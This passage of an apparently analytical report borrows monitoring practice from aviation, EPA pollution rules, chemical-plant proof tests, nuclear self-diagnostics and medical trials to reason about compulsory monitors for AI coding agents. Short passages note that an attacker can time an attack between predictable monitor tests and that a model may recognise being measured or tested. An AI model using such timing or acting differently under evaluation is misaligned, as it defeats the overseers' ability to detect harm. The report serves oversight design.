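The FAA's 2011 guidance warns that repeated clean results may not justify dropping a task or lengthening its interval, so an airline may have to keep testing a smoke detector even after years without finding a fault. At the failure rate assumed above, a detector tested every 1,000 hours would pass about 999 tests in 1,000, so the safety assessment already predicted a long run of passes. In general, the FAA would relax the task only if experience across the world's fleet showed that the assumed failure rates were too pessimistic and a new calculation supported the change.

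The FAA considers some inspections necessary even when a calculation suggests that a failure could stay hidden for an aircraft's whole life without breaking the numerical limit. This applies when the hidden failure would leave the aircraft one failure away from a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. Engineers can also propose a compulsory task based on judgement, provided they explain their reasoning and the experience behind it.

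An airline can sometimes postpone a scheduled task on one aircraft because of an unexpected problem. The manufacturer's document must define the longest permitted delay, and the local regulator must agree before the airline postpones the task. Airlines can't use repeated delays to lengthen the interval for a whole fleet.

The FAA prefers that manufacturers address a hidden failure with a reliable built-in monitor that reveals the failure when it happens. A compulsory inspection is the alternative when such a monitor would be impractical or much more expensive than inspecting the part.

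The FAA doesn't want a monitor on everything. Designers have to consider false warnings as well as missed ones, whether the monitor could fail unnoticed and need its own compulsory check, and whether an inspection would do more harm than good. A self-test each time the aircraft powers up is sometimes an alternative to a monitor or an inspection.

### How air-pollution regulators choose

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote a simpler selection test for factories in its Compliance Assurance Monitoring rule (40 CFR Part 64). The rule aims to provide "a reasonable assurance of compliance" with pollution limits (EPA, 1997). It focuses on equipment that needs a pollution control device to stay within those limits.

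Part 64 covers major sources, sites whose emissions are large enough to reach a legal threshold, if they need a federal operating permit. It applies to one piece of equipment and one pollutant at a time. FindLaw (2025) reproduces the start of the test, and GlobalSpec's *Compliance Assurance Monitoring* gives the final condition in full. The equipment needs monitoring if it meets all three conditions:

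- It is subject to an emission limit or standard for that pollutant, other than one that the rule exempts.
- It uses a control device to meet the limit.
- Without the device, it could emit at least as much of the pollutant in a year as would make a whole site a major source.

The last condition is deliberately independent of how well the device works. A clean chimney doesn't exempt a furnace with an excellent filter from monitoring, because the chimney may be clean only while the filter works.

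The definition of a control device narrows the rule considerably. The EPA (2019) text excludes passive measures that stop pollution from forming, such as lids, seals and cleaner fuel. It also excludes what EPA (2020) calls "inherent process equipment", which a factory needs to run properly or safely. Equipment that recovers material can also qualify for this exclusion if the owner documents that its main purpose isn't to comply with pollution rules. A flour mill might collect its dust to sell it, but the exclusion doesn't apply if the mill has to run its collector more efficiently than normal to meet the pollution limit.

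For example, a furniture factory might have a large sanding machine with a permit that limits its dust and a fabric filter that keeps it within the limit. The machine could produce 400 tons of dust a year, of which the filter catches 99%, leaving 4 tons. If the threshold for a major source is 100 tons and the factory as a whole exceeds it, the sander meets all three conditions, because the threshold is compared with the 400 tons it could produce before filtering.

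Part 64 doesn't apply to a smaller saw at the factory because the saw could emit only 60 tons even without its filter. It also doesn't apply to a boiler that meets its limit by burning cleaner fuel, because the boiler has no control device. Other rules may still require the factory to monitor both.

The factory can monitor the filter without measuring the dust directly, for example by tracking the difference in air pressure across it. This difference can fall when the fabric tears and rise when dust clogs it. The factory sets a normal range for the difference, and under the rule, a departure from that range is an "excursion". If the factory averages its readings over a period, it compares the average with the range.

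Averaging can hide a brief problem. Suppose the normal pressure range is 2 to 6 units and a factory records readings of 4, 4, 4 and 0.5 in an hour. The last reading is well below the range, but the average is about 3.1, so there is no excursion if the factory averages by the hour. An excursion also doesn't prove that the factory broke its emission limit, because pressure is only an indirect measure of how much dust is escaping.

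Part 64 is usually said to require at least four readings an hour for larger equipment and at least one a day for the rest. Size here generally means emissions with the control device working, so the sander, at 4 tons a year, would need only a daily reading. Anyone relying on these figures should check them against section 64.3 of the rule.

If they are right, the two parts of the rule fit together awkwardly. The sander needs monitoring because of what it would emit without a filter, but the schedule depends on what it emits with one. If the filter failed completely just after a daily reading, the sander could release about 1.1 tons of dust before the next, more than a quarter of what it normally emits in a year. A factory with a weaker filter would have to take readings more often, even though a failure would increase its emissions by less.

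### What each method requires people to know

MSG-3 analysts need to know what each part does, how it can fail and what would happen if it did. For a certification maintenance requirement, they often also need failure rates. This takes a lot of expert work, but it can justify a check on almost anything, including a smoke detector that does nothing on an ordinary flight. The method's main weakness is that it assigns no task to a failure that nobody anticipated.

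Part 64 requires much less knowledge. An inspector can apply its test with a permit, a list of control devices and an estimate of uncontrolled emissions. The factory then needs an indicator that changes when the device stops working properly, but nobody has to predict every cause of failure. For example, a pressure gauge can reveal a torn filter whether a mechanic tore the fabric or it wore out.

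The EPA could write such a simple test only because pollution limits and annual tonnages already existed. The test misses harms that have no limit. It also examines each piece of equipment separately, so ten saws that could each produce 60 tons of dust would all fall below the threshold in the example. MSG-3 similarly misses combinations of three or more failures.

When analysts lacked information or couldn't agree, Nowlan and Heap's "default strategy" had them make a cautious initial decision and revise it as evidence came in from real operations. This protects against uncertainty about a known failure, but it can't help with a failure that nobody has identified.

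For a coding agent, the aviation method would work better on the monitors than on the model. An operator can list the ways a command classifier might fail, such as crashing or losing its connection to the agent. For each failure, the operator can ask whether anyone would notice and whether a single destructive command let through in the meantime would cause serious harm. If the failure would go unnoticed and the harm would be serious, the operator could regularly send the classifier a harmless command that it ought to flag. A similar list for the model would be much less complete, because customers keep finding new uses for it and its behaviour can vary.

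The operator could apply the EPA's approach by measuring what the agent can do with its safeguards switched off, just as the EPA estimates emissions without the filter. However, AI regulators would first need a threshold as clear as the EPA's, which is set in tons per year. Unlike a fabric filter, a model may also recognise that it is being measured, so regulators would need indicators that remain reliable when that happens.

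## How often does a required check have to run?

Aviation engineers can use a smoke detector's failure rate and the interval between tests to estimate how much of the time it will be broken. The same calculation works for any safeguard that can fail without anyone noticing, including a classifier that watches a coding agent. The agent's operator must decide both how often the monitor examines the agent and how often someone tests the monitor. The calculation applies to the second decision.

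### How long a failure stays hidden

Call the failure rate λ and the time between tests τ. Assume for now that every test finds any failure and that staff repair it at once. McHenry (1997), in *Nuclear Power Plant Surveillance Issues for Extended Operating Cycles*, gives the probability that random failure has disabled a safeguard by time t as 1 − e^(−λt). This probability is zero just after a test and climbs until the next one. Its average over the whole interval is the share of time that the safeguard is out of action:

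1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ)

When λτ is small, this is very close to λτ/2. The chance of a failure during the interval is about λτ, and since a failure is about equally likely at any moment, on average it happens halfway through and stays hidden for the other half.

Suppose a classifier fails once every 100 days on average, a rate of 0.01 a day. If the operator tests it every 30 days, it will be out of action about 14% of the time, by the exact formula. Daily testing reduces this to 0.5%. The shortcut gives a close estimate of 15% for monthly testing, but for yearly testing it gives an impossible 183%, compared with the exact answer of 73%.

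### How chemical plants set their intervals

Chemical plants rely on automatic systems that step in when, for example, the pressure in a tank gets too high. IEC 61511, an international standard for these systems, requires "proof tests" for hidden failures. The original edition (IEC, 2003) required plants to set the frequency of these tests from the calculated average probability that the system would fail when needed. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* (2019) quotes a similar requirement from the 2016 edition.

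The calculation starts with the tolerable accident rate. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* describes a tank whose pressure would exceed its design limit once every five years without protection, but the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years. A single protective system would have to fail less than once in every 2,000 times it was needed.

The standard gives no method for turning that probability into a test interval, so engineers usually borrow λτ/2 or a similar formula from a related standard. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) works through the example of a flare system, which burns off gas released from other equipment. A valve must open when pressure builds up, with a mechanical backup if it doesn't. The sensor, controller and valve together have about four dangerous failures per million hours.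 If the plant needs the valve twice a year, staff must test it every 2,439 hours, or between three and four times a year.

The required number of tests grows with the number of emergencies. With ten emergencies a year, staff would need to run 18 tests. To also make accidents ten times rarer, they would need to run 180. Lundteigen and her colleagues consider testing on that scale unrealistic and warn that it would wear out the equipment. They suggest counting the valve's successful responses to real emergencies alongside regular tests.

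AI monitors have to act much more often than emergency valves. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* gives a rule of thumb that the rate of emergencies multiplied by the test interval should be far below one, so that tests usually find a failure before an emergency occurs. If a coding agent issues 100 harmful commands a day, its operator would have to test the classifier meant to catch them much more often than every 14 minutes to meet this rule. A daily test would limit how many harmful commands get past a broken classifier, but some would almost certainly get through before anyone noticed the failure.

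Plants can also test less often by improving the equipment. Guidance published with the standard (IEC, 2003) describes companies that add backups and better components, then calculate the longest test interval the design allows. Others set one interval for a whole plant, such as a year, and design every system to suit it. Separate intervals for each system are harder to track, and calculating the longest one can encourage designs that barely meet the target. A regulator with many AI operators to inspect would probably find a common interval easier to enforce.

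A backup's benefit is limited because the same problem can disable both copies. In one IEC example that accounts for this, adding a second valve cuts the probability of failure only about fivefold. Similarly, two classifiers built on the same language model could share a weakness.

### What if tests are expensive?

By itself, λτ/2 always favours more testing. To find a sensible limit, let c be the cost of one test and u the cost of each day that a failure goes undetected. Testing costs c/τ a day, and hidden failures cost about λτu/2 a day. The total is lowest when these two amounts are equal, which happens when

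τ = √(2c/(λu))

Suppose that each day of undetected failure costs $10,000 for the classifier that fails every 100 days on average. If a test takes $50 of an engineer's time, the best interval is one day. An automatic test that costs one cent should run about every 20 minutes. A $20,000 exercise in which specialists try to sneak attacks past the classifier should run about every 20 days, if the failures it looks for are as common and as costly. An operator may therefore need to run different tests of the same monitor at different intervals.

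Because of the square root, rough estimates are good enough. If the operator's estimate of u is four times too low, the interval will be twice as long as it should be, but the total cost will be only 25% above the minimum.

A more serious problem is that an operator that pays for all the testing but bears only 1% of the harm would choose an interval ten times too long. That is a reason to make the test compulsory and to base the longest permitted interval on a tolerable level of harm, as chemical plants do. Operators could still test more often if it saved them money.

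Tests also reduce protection if they take the safeguard out of service. A daily test that switches a classifier off for 15 minutes leaves it off 1% of the time, twice as long as hidden failures would with daily testing. Operators can avoid this by sending test commands through the classifier while it runs as normal.

### Which assumptions fail for AI

The formulas assume the failure rate is constant. This is a reasonable approximation for many electronic parts, but a classifier might work well for months and then fail on the day a developer updates the agent or someone publishes a way around the classifier. A failure rate calculated from those months would not predict either kind of failure.

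They also assume that tests are perfect. HSE gives an invented example of a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year. If staff test it fully every four years, its average probability of failing when needed is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which detects slightly more than half of the failures, reduces that probability to 0.015. Even an hourly partial test couldn't bring it below 0.014, because the remaining failures would go undetected for up to four years.

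Full tests can be hard to arrange. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* notes that testing some parts would destroy them, while others are dangerous to test or can't be tested in the usual way while the plant is running. For a classifier, it is hard to know what to test. Sending a harmless command that it always flags can confirm that it is switched on and connected, but not that it would recognise a new kind of attack, however often the command is sent.

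The least accurate assumption is that failures occur independently of the tests. That may be true of a valve, but an attacker can learn the test schedule. Suppose an attack takes ten days and any test during that time would catch it. If tests run every 30 days on known dates, the attacker can start just after one and always finish before the next. If they run at random times, once every 30 days on average, the chance of a test during the attack is about 28%.

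Random timing doesn't help against a model that recognises tests, so the formulas are least useful for deciding how often to repeat an evaluation of such a model. They are most useful for deciding how often to check monitors for ordinary breakdowns.

### How much of the activity to examine

How often a check runs does not determine what share of tasks it examines. In a hypothetical service, agents complete 10 million tasks a day, of which 100 (one in 100,000) are harmful. The operator's monitor catches 80% of the harmful tasks it examines and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

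| | Random 1% of tasks | Every task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks examined per day | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Harmful tasks caught, on average | 0.8 | 80 |
| Chance of catching at least one | About 55% | Almost 100% |
| False alarms | About 100 | About 10,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 0.8% | About 0.8% |

The 1% sample contains one harmful task a day on average, and the monitor has an 80% chance of catching it. The chance of catching at least one in a day is therefore about 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55%. Over four days it rises to 96%. Sampling is an inexpensive way to discover that customers are misusing an agent, provided the misuse continues for a few days, but it is unlikely to stop a particular harmful task, which has less than a 1% chance of being caught.

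Full coverage is much better at stopping harm than sampling, but someone has to check the alarms. At five minutes each, the operator would need about 105 people working eight-hour days, and more than 99% of the alarms they checked would be false. Hospitals have seen how too many alarms affect staff. Sampling reduces the workload to about one person but doesn't make each alarm more likely to be real, because it removes true and false alarms in the same proportion.

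A second monitor could check the first one's alarms before a person sees them. If it kept 90% of the real alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, people would receive about 72 real alarms and 100 false ones a day. The operator would lose about eight real alarms a day, but the rest would be manageable. This works only if the two monitors don't tend to make the same mistakes.

When a random sample of tasks contains no harmful ones, operators can use the statistical "rule of three" to estimate how high the true rate of harmful tasks could still be. If the sample has n tasks, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. This is because, if the rate were 3/n, a sample of that size would contain no harmful tasks only about 5% of the time (e^(−3) is roughly 0.05).

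After a clean sample of 100,000 tasks, the harmful rate could therefore still be as high as three in 100,000, or 300 harmful tasks a day in this service. Since the monitor misses a fifth of harmful tasks, the limit rises to about 375. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the operator would need about 3.75 million tasks without a detection. These figures assume that the sample is random and that the monitor catches the harms in use as well as it did in testing. If an attacker has found a type of harm that the monitor never catches, a clean sample of any size gives no evidence about how often that harm occurs.

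### When a check must be continuous

In the worst case, harm begins just after a check, and the operator has to wait for the next check and then for a person or system to respond. A periodic check can prevent the harm in that case only if the interval between checks plus the response time is shorter than the time the harm takes to develop.

One of IEC's examples is a chemical reactor heated by steam. If its pressure goes above 10 bar, the safety system has 20 seconds to shut off the steam before a dangerous reaction begins. Checking the pressure every minute would be too slow, and so would calling an engineer. Process engineers call the time available to prevent an accident the "process safety time". Brown (2000), an HSE specialist, explains its effect on how often safety equipment must check itself.

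For a coding agent, the time available to prevent harm depends on what goes wrong. Deleting a database may take a second, so a monitor has to examine the command before it runs and be able to block it. Copying a large database to an outside server might take two hours. A check every 30 minutes could be enough if an engineer could stop the transfer within an hour of detection, because the copying would then last at most 90 minutes. A gradual decline in the quality of the agent's code might do little damage for weeks, so a weekly sample could catch it in time.

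If the engineer needed three hours to respond, even continuous monitoring wouldn't stop the copying in time, so the operator would need to let the monitor pause the agent automatically. An operator who takes six hours to respond gains at most one hour by replacing an hourly check with a continuous one, and should probably spend the money on responding faster instead.

### When to follow events instead of the clock

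Testing at fixed intervals makes sense when a failure could happen at any time. If failures tend to follow particular events, testing after those events is better. Suppose a classifier breaks only when the developer updates the agent, and updates come about once a month on unpredictable dates. A monthly test on a fixed date would leave each failure hidden for about 15 days on average. A test after each update would find it straight away, with roughly the same number of tests.

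IEC (2003) requires a full proof test after any change to the software logic of a plant's safety system, unless the plant reviews the change and tests the affected parts appropriately. It can also be better to schedule checks by amount of use than by date. McHenry suggests that a motor would probably last longer if mechanics changed its oil after a certain running time. An AI operator could schedule a review after every million tasks, so that a sudden rise in use would bring the next review forward.

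A check triggered by an event won't run if nobody notices the event. An operator that rents a model may not learn of an update, and an attacker won't announce a new method. A required check therefore usually needs a maximum time between runs as well.

IEC describes a combination of the two in a plant that makes chemicals in batches. A safety valve operates once per batch, typically every eight hours, and software confirms each time that the valve has reached its safe position. If the valve fails this check, or if 168 hours pass without one, the system keeps the valve closed and raises an alarm. Skipping the test for more than a week therefore stops production. Similarly, a coding agent could lose its permission to run commands if its classifier hadn't passed a test in the past hour.

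### Can equipment that checks itself replace periodic tests?

Much modern digital equipment continuously checks itself for faults. Eagle-21, a system that monitors conditions in nuclear reactors, has a timer that its main processor must keep resetting. If the processor stops, the timer runs out and the equipment sends the signal that would help shut down the reactor, so a failure that would otherwise be hidden becomes obvious.

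Muhlheim, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Technical Specification Surveillance Interval Extension Using Self-Diagnostics*, studied whether such self-checks could help nuclear plants that control their own test intervals lengthen them. In principle, if self-checks catch 90% of dangerous failures, hidden failures occur at a tenth of the original rate. The classifier that needed a daily test to keep its hidden downtime at 0.5% would then need one only every ten days. Self-checks also don't require taking equipment out of service, and they leave less room for human error.

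In the study's pilot, records from one digital system at a nuclear utility showed that either the system itself or operators detected more than 90% of its failures. The researchers couldn't work out what share of all possible failures the self-checks would catch, partly because the design was confidential. They add that the share can never reach 100%, since nobody knows every way the equipment could fail.

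The researchers had stronger evidence on drift, in which an instrument's readings slowly become inaccurate. Of the ten apparent cases in the records, seven seemed to involve test equipment, and the system itself identified the other three. They estimated that undetected drift would occur less than once in a million hours of reactor operation. With no undetected cases to count, they used a standard convention that treats zero events as half an event. The rule of three would treat it as three events, so the same data can't rule out a rate six times higher. The plant was also still running periodic tests that could have revealed drift the self-checks missed, and plants that gave up those tests would lose that evidence.

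The pilot couldn't show whether self-checks justify longer test intervals where a failure would matter most, because failures of the chosen system had little effect on the plant's overall risk. Extending its test interval from 184 days to 18 months was acceptable even without counting the self-checks. The researchers instead proposed using the self-checks to monitor performance during the longer interval and to replace a separate analysis of drift. They acknowledge that self-checks can't replace every periodic test. Self-checks that do replace a test may themselves need periodic testing, unless their failures are obvious or make little difference to risk.

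A busy AI monitor's alarm count provides a simple check that the monitor is still running. The monitor that examines all 10 million tasks raises about seven alarms a minute, nearly all of them false. If alarms arrive at a steady average rate, two minutes would pass without one by chance only about once in a million times, so operators could quickly detect a crash. But the count would hardly change if the monitor stopped recognising one rare kind of attack.

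That second type of failure still needs a periodic test by someone who tries new attacks, and nuclear practice is least helpful for it. The international standard that Muhlheim and colleagues use classifies self-checks as catching 60%, 90% or 99% of failures, but it covers only hardware. They describe the equivalent analysis for software as an open question, so an operator that claimed its classifier's self-checks catch 90% of failures would have no settled way to prove it.

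## What does medical evidence show about compulsory continuous monitoring?

A monitor prevents harm only if someone responds in time and in the right way, so a monitor that passes every self-check can still do no good. Medical researchers have directly tested whether monitors help by randomly assigning patients to have a continuous monitor or not. These trials measure the effect of monitors, which isn't quite the same as the effect of requiring them. The evidence about a requirement comes from Harvard.

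### Harvard's accident count

In the mid-1980s, Harvard Medical School's malpractice insurer asked whether anaesthetists could prevent more of their worst accidents. A committee studied past claims and concluded that closer monitoring would help. *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) describes the resulting rules, which were compulsory in all nine of the school's anaesthesia departments. An anaesthetist had to be present throughout and monitor the patient's breathing and circulation continuously. The departments accepted the rules with little dissent.

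Eichhorn later counted 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia in more than a million cases at the nine hospitals between 1976 and 1988, according to *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*. Reviewers judged eight preventable, because staff had failed to ventilate the patient or supply enough oxygen. Only one accident happened after the standards took effect in mid-1985.

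This is encouraging but weak evidence. About a quarter of the period came after mid-1985. If the cases were spread evenly and the standards made no difference, there would still be roughly a one in five chance that at most one of the 11 accidents fell in that quarter.

Anaesthesia was also becoming safer for other reasons, and some anaesthetists give better training and safer drugs as much credit as monitoring. A 1985 report put annual US deaths from general anaesthesia at about half the 1970s estimate of 5,000. Harvard's rules came too late to explain that fall, but monitors were already spreading and may have contributed to it.

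### More low oxygen found, no fewer complications

Moller and colleagues published a much stronger test in 1993. They randomly assigned operating theatres in Denmark to use pulse oximeters or not, and followed 20,802 patients. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviews this trial and four smaller ones for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. Nine-tenths of the patients in the five trials came from the Danish one.

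Staff found low blood oxygen in 7.9% of the patients with oximeters and 0.4% of the others. They acted on these findings, giving a high flow of oxygen in the recovery room to 6.5% of monitored patients and 2.8% of the others. But 10% of monitored patients had complications after surgery, compared with 9.4% of the others, and about 1% of each group died in hospital. Seven deaths may have been due to anaesthesia, three of them in the monitored group.

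The twentyfold gap in low oxygen reflects how often staff noticed it, not how often it happened. In a smaller Danish trial, every patient wore an oximeter, but staff couldn't see the readings for the control group. Low oxygen in the recovery room was 1.5 to three times as common in that group. Oximeters therefore reduced low oxygen, but most episodes were probably too mild to cause lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that raising a patient's oxygen from marginal to satisfactory probably makes no difference to the outcome.

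The large trial had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complications from 9.5% to 8%, so it is unlikely to have missed a substantial reduction. Fewer monitored patients showed signs of poor blood supply to the heart (12, against 26 of the others), but the trial compared so many outcomes that this may have been chance. It was too small to test whether oximeters prevent rare catastrophes. Nearly all the data came from hospitals with high standards of care, where staff without an oximeter still watched patients closely.

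The anaesthetists were more enthusiastic. In a questionnaire, 18% reported at least one case in which an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event, and 80% felt more secure using one. Some of those reports may have been right, but an anaesthetist who corrects a problem can't see what would have happened otherwise. For the same reason, regulators should be cautious about AI operators' reports of how many disasters their monitors have prevented.

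### How monitoring in childbirth led to more surgery

A cardiotocograph (CTG) records a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions during labour. It is meant to show when the baby is short of oxygen, so that doctors can deliver it quickly. Hospitals made continuous CTG standard before researchers had run most of the trials of it, according to *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance*.

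Cochrane's *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (2017) reviewed 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. Twelve of them compared continuous CTG with listening to the baby's heart at intervals. The full text of *Continuous cardiotocography* (2019) gives the typical rates:

| Outcome, per 1,000 births | Listening at intervals | Continuous CTG | Could the difference easily be chance? |
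|---|---|---|---|
| Baby dies during or soon after labour | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Newborn has seizures | 3 | 1 | No |
| Child has cerebral palsy | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Caesarean section | 36 | 59 | No |
| Delivery with instruments, such as forceps | 102 | 118 | No |

Continuous monitoring roughly halved seizures. Its effect on deaths is unclear, since the results are compatible with anything from a 41% fall to a 23% rise. There were also about 23 more caesareans per 1,000 births, which carry risks that the trials didn't assess. The reviewers rated the evidence on seizures as moderate quality and the evidence on deaths and caesareans as low. Most of the trials took place before 1994.

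The extra operations are unsurprising, because the traces predict harm poorly. In one study cited by the review, the false-positive rate for predicting cerebral palsy was as high as 99.8%, even from markedly abnormal traces. Staff also disagree about what a trace shows, and the same person may read it differently on another day.

Some evidence suggests that continuous monitoring has a benefit that the overall death rate doesn't show. *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, the protocol for a trial of software that helps staff interpret CTG, cites an analysis that counted only deaths due to lack of oxygen during labour. In that analysis, continuous monitoring reduced the odds of these deaths by 58% (95% confidence interval 2% to 83%). The overall rate could plausibly obscure such an effect, because it includes deaths from unrelated causes that CTG can't prevent. But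 the estimate is very uncertain, and it depends on judgements about the cause of each death.

These trials changed the monitoring method as well as its timing. Only one, with 4,044 women, compared continuous with intermittent use of the same machine, and it found no clear difference in caesareans or instrumental deliveries. The extra surgery may therefore have come from the detailed trace rather than from monitoring continuously.

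Hospitals may have kept using continuous CTG partly to protect themselves. In a synthesis of 11 studies that the Cochrane reviewers cite, maternity staff thought a trace made criticism and lawsuits less likely, but recognised that it could give a false sense of security. An AI operator might value complete logs for the same reason, even if they protect no one else.

### Why finding more problems may not reduce harm

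A monitor helps only when staff would otherwise have missed a serious problem, the alarm comes early enough and the response works. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of dangerous events, staff would have noticed half of those anyway, and their response to the rest succeeds half the time. The monitor then prevents only 20% of the harm, minus any harm its false alarms cause.

How staff respond to a monitor is often the hardest part of monitoring to study. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on two surgical wards at a hospital in North Carolina. Every patient wore a wrist monitor that recorded vital signs continuously. On one ward, nurses could see the readings and received alerts on their phones. On the other, the researchers covered the displays, and nurses relied mainly on checks every four hours. The wards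 swapped conditions roughly every four weeks for a year.

Among the 798 higher-risk patients in the analysis, continuous monitoring cut the median time patients spent with low oxygen over two days from 104 minutes to 71. It didn't significantly reduce time with low blood pressure or a fast heart rate. Fewer of the continuously monitored patients died (four, compared with seven) or moved to intensive care (21, compared with 31), but these differences could be due to chance. Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was at least ten times too small to test such outcomes, and that half an hour less of low oxygen may not matter clinically.

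The researchers also couldn't tell what nurses had done in response to the alerts, because the wards' records were too poor. Similar shares of both groups started oxygen therapy. The researchers suspect that nurses responded in simpler ways, such as moving patients or encouraging them to breathe deeply. Without a record of the responses, nobody can say why low oxygen improved and blood pressure didn't.

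Khanna and colleagues compare their results with a Danish trial of 400 patients, published in 2025, in which continuous monitoring reduced the time patients spent with very low oxygen by an average of 47 minutes a day. They think the Danish system may have worked better because it used AI and displayed information on staff's mobile devices. That trial tested AI for monitoring patients, so it doesn't show whether monitoring a clinical AI tool makes the tool safer.

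False alarms can cause harm if people or software act on them, as happened with CTG. The hypothetical monitor in the last section raised about 10,000 false alarms a day while catching 80 harmful tasks. If it automatically stopped every task it flagged, and one wrongful stop in 100 did damage, such as leaving a database half updated, it would cause about 100 damaging incidents a day while preventing 80 harmful tasks.

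### How alarms affect staff

False alarms also make staff slower to respond to real ones. The Joint Commission (2013), which accredits US hospitals, warned that constant alarms were causing "alarm fatigue" and putting patients at serious risk. It estimated that 85% to 99% of alarm signals need no clinical intervention (reported in Becker's ASC, *Joint Commission issues alert on medical device alarm safety*). Staff may stop noticing alarms, turn them down or switch them off.

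Healthcare providers reported 98 alarm-related events to the Joint Commission between January 2009 and June 2012, 94 of them in hospitals, according to ECRI (2013), a patient-safety organisation. Eighty patients died and 13 permanently lost some bodily function. Alarm fatigue may have killed more people than this, because providers under-report such events, or fewer, because "alarm-related" covers more than fatigue. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 50* lists alarms that sound alike and unchanged default settings among the problems.

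In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) measured how the number of alarms affected response times. They recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments, with an average of one every 30 seconds in the urban and academic hospitals. Staff typically acknowledged high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and low-severity ones in a little over two minutes, though acknowledging an alarm isn't the same as treating the patient. They estimated that an extra 120 alarms an hour would add about one second to the response time for high-severity alarms and 25 seconds for the rest. Ranking alarms by severity seems to have helped staff keep responding quickly to the urgent ones, and AI operators could rank their alarms too.

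Hospitals can also try to reduce alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of such efforts in intensive care, describes a US study that adjusted the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by 15%. Alarms that needed no action fell by 43%, apparently without reducing patient safety. But the study wasn't randomised, and rare harms are hard to rule out.

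*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of removing alarms that tell nurses when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Earlier research had found that 52% of these alarms were false, and that nurses who weren't already in the room took 65 seconds on average to respond, which is long enough for a patient to fall. Eighteen wards in Melbourne began with their usual alarms, then switched to few or none at randomly assigned dates over ten months.

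Hospital managers and clinicians had decided that the alarms would be worth using only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 patient-days, when the usual rate was about ten. By this standard, reducing the alarms was just acceptable, because the trial could rule out an increase of more than 2.00 falls. The trial couldn't show that eliminating them was acceptable, because the increase could have been as high as 3.68. Patients on wards that were meant to have no alarms reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often.

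The result supports cutting back on alarms only for people willing to accept that falls might rise by a fifth. Wards that were supposed to eliminate the alarms had done so in only 29 of 45 monthly records, partly because staff could still use one if they judged it essential.

### Can a requirement be justified without a trial?

Anaesthetists have a good case for requiring oximeters anyway. The Harvard accidents occurred in about 11 of every million cases. A trial would need about 8.5 million patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. The Danish trial's failure to find fewer complications therefore provides almost no evidence about whether oximeters prevent such accidents.

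There is also a clear reason to expect a benefit. A patient who isn't getting enough oxygen can die or suffer brain damage, and an oximeter can reveal the problem while an anaesthetist is in the room to fix it. Monitoring is also cheap, since most of the cost is in buying the equipment. A requirement may do more good at careless hospitals than at those that volunteer for trials. When Harvard's standards appeared, insurance data showed that even basic monitoring had been missing in many accidents.

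Studies of past accidents, which supporters also cite, are less convincing. Tinker, Dull and colleagues (1989), in *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, had anaesthetists review 1,175 malpractice claims and judge whether more monitoring could have prevented the harm. Pedersen and colleagues report that the reviewers considered nearly 60% of the deaths and cases of brain damage preventable. But the reviewers knew that each case had ended badly, and they had no comparison group of similar, unharmed patients.

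The weakness in the general argument is that people could have said much the same about CTG, which had a plausible mechanism and was meant to prevent a rare and terrible harm. The main difference is that after a false alarm, an anaesthetist checks the patient and perhaps gives some oxygen, while an obstetrician may perform a caesarean. Requiring a monitor without trial evidence is therefore easier to defend when the response to a false alarm is quick and harmless. For a coding agent, this would favour a monitor that triggers a second review over one that shuts down the customer's job.

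### Testing a monitor before everyone depends on it

It may be too late to test a monitor once it has become standard. Pedersen and colleagues found no randomised trials of oximetry published after 2006, and many anaesthetists in rich countries now refuse to work without an oximeter. Regulators who want evidence about a compulsory AI monitor should therefore plan to collect it while they introduce the requirement.

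The ward trials suggest two ways to do this. Regulators could phase in the requirement in a random order, much as the Melbourne wards phased out their alarms. Or an operator could run a new monitor on every task but act on its alarms for only a random half of customers, much as Khanna and colleagues covered the displays on one ward. They still let alerts through for extreme readings, such as a heart rate above 150, and an operator could keep blocking the most dangerous commands for all customers.

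AI operators could run much larger trials than hospitals can. A service that completes 10 million tasks a day would reach the 8.5 million cases that a trial of Harvard's accidents would need in less than a day, although some AI disasters may be rarer than those accidents. The operator would have to count harm the same way in the monitored and unmonitored groups, without relying on the alarms. For example, it could check how often customers restore lost data from backups. Otherwise, the monitored group could appear to suffer more harm because the monitor found more of it, just as Danish patients with oximeters appeared to have low oxygen 20 times as often.

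## Which AI monitoring do laws and government rules require?

Very few AI rules make a specific monitor compulsory, which a rule must do before regulators can test that compulsory monitor on half of an operator's customers. Most of the laws and government policies of 2025 and 2026 require a company or agency to have some system for monitoring but let it choose the monitors. They set many deadlines and intervals, but nearly all of these apply to reports, reviews and records, not to the monitoring checks.

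### High-risk systems in the EU

Most of the monitoring duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Others serve purposes that the Act lists, including hiring, credit scoring and border control. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which sells the system under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

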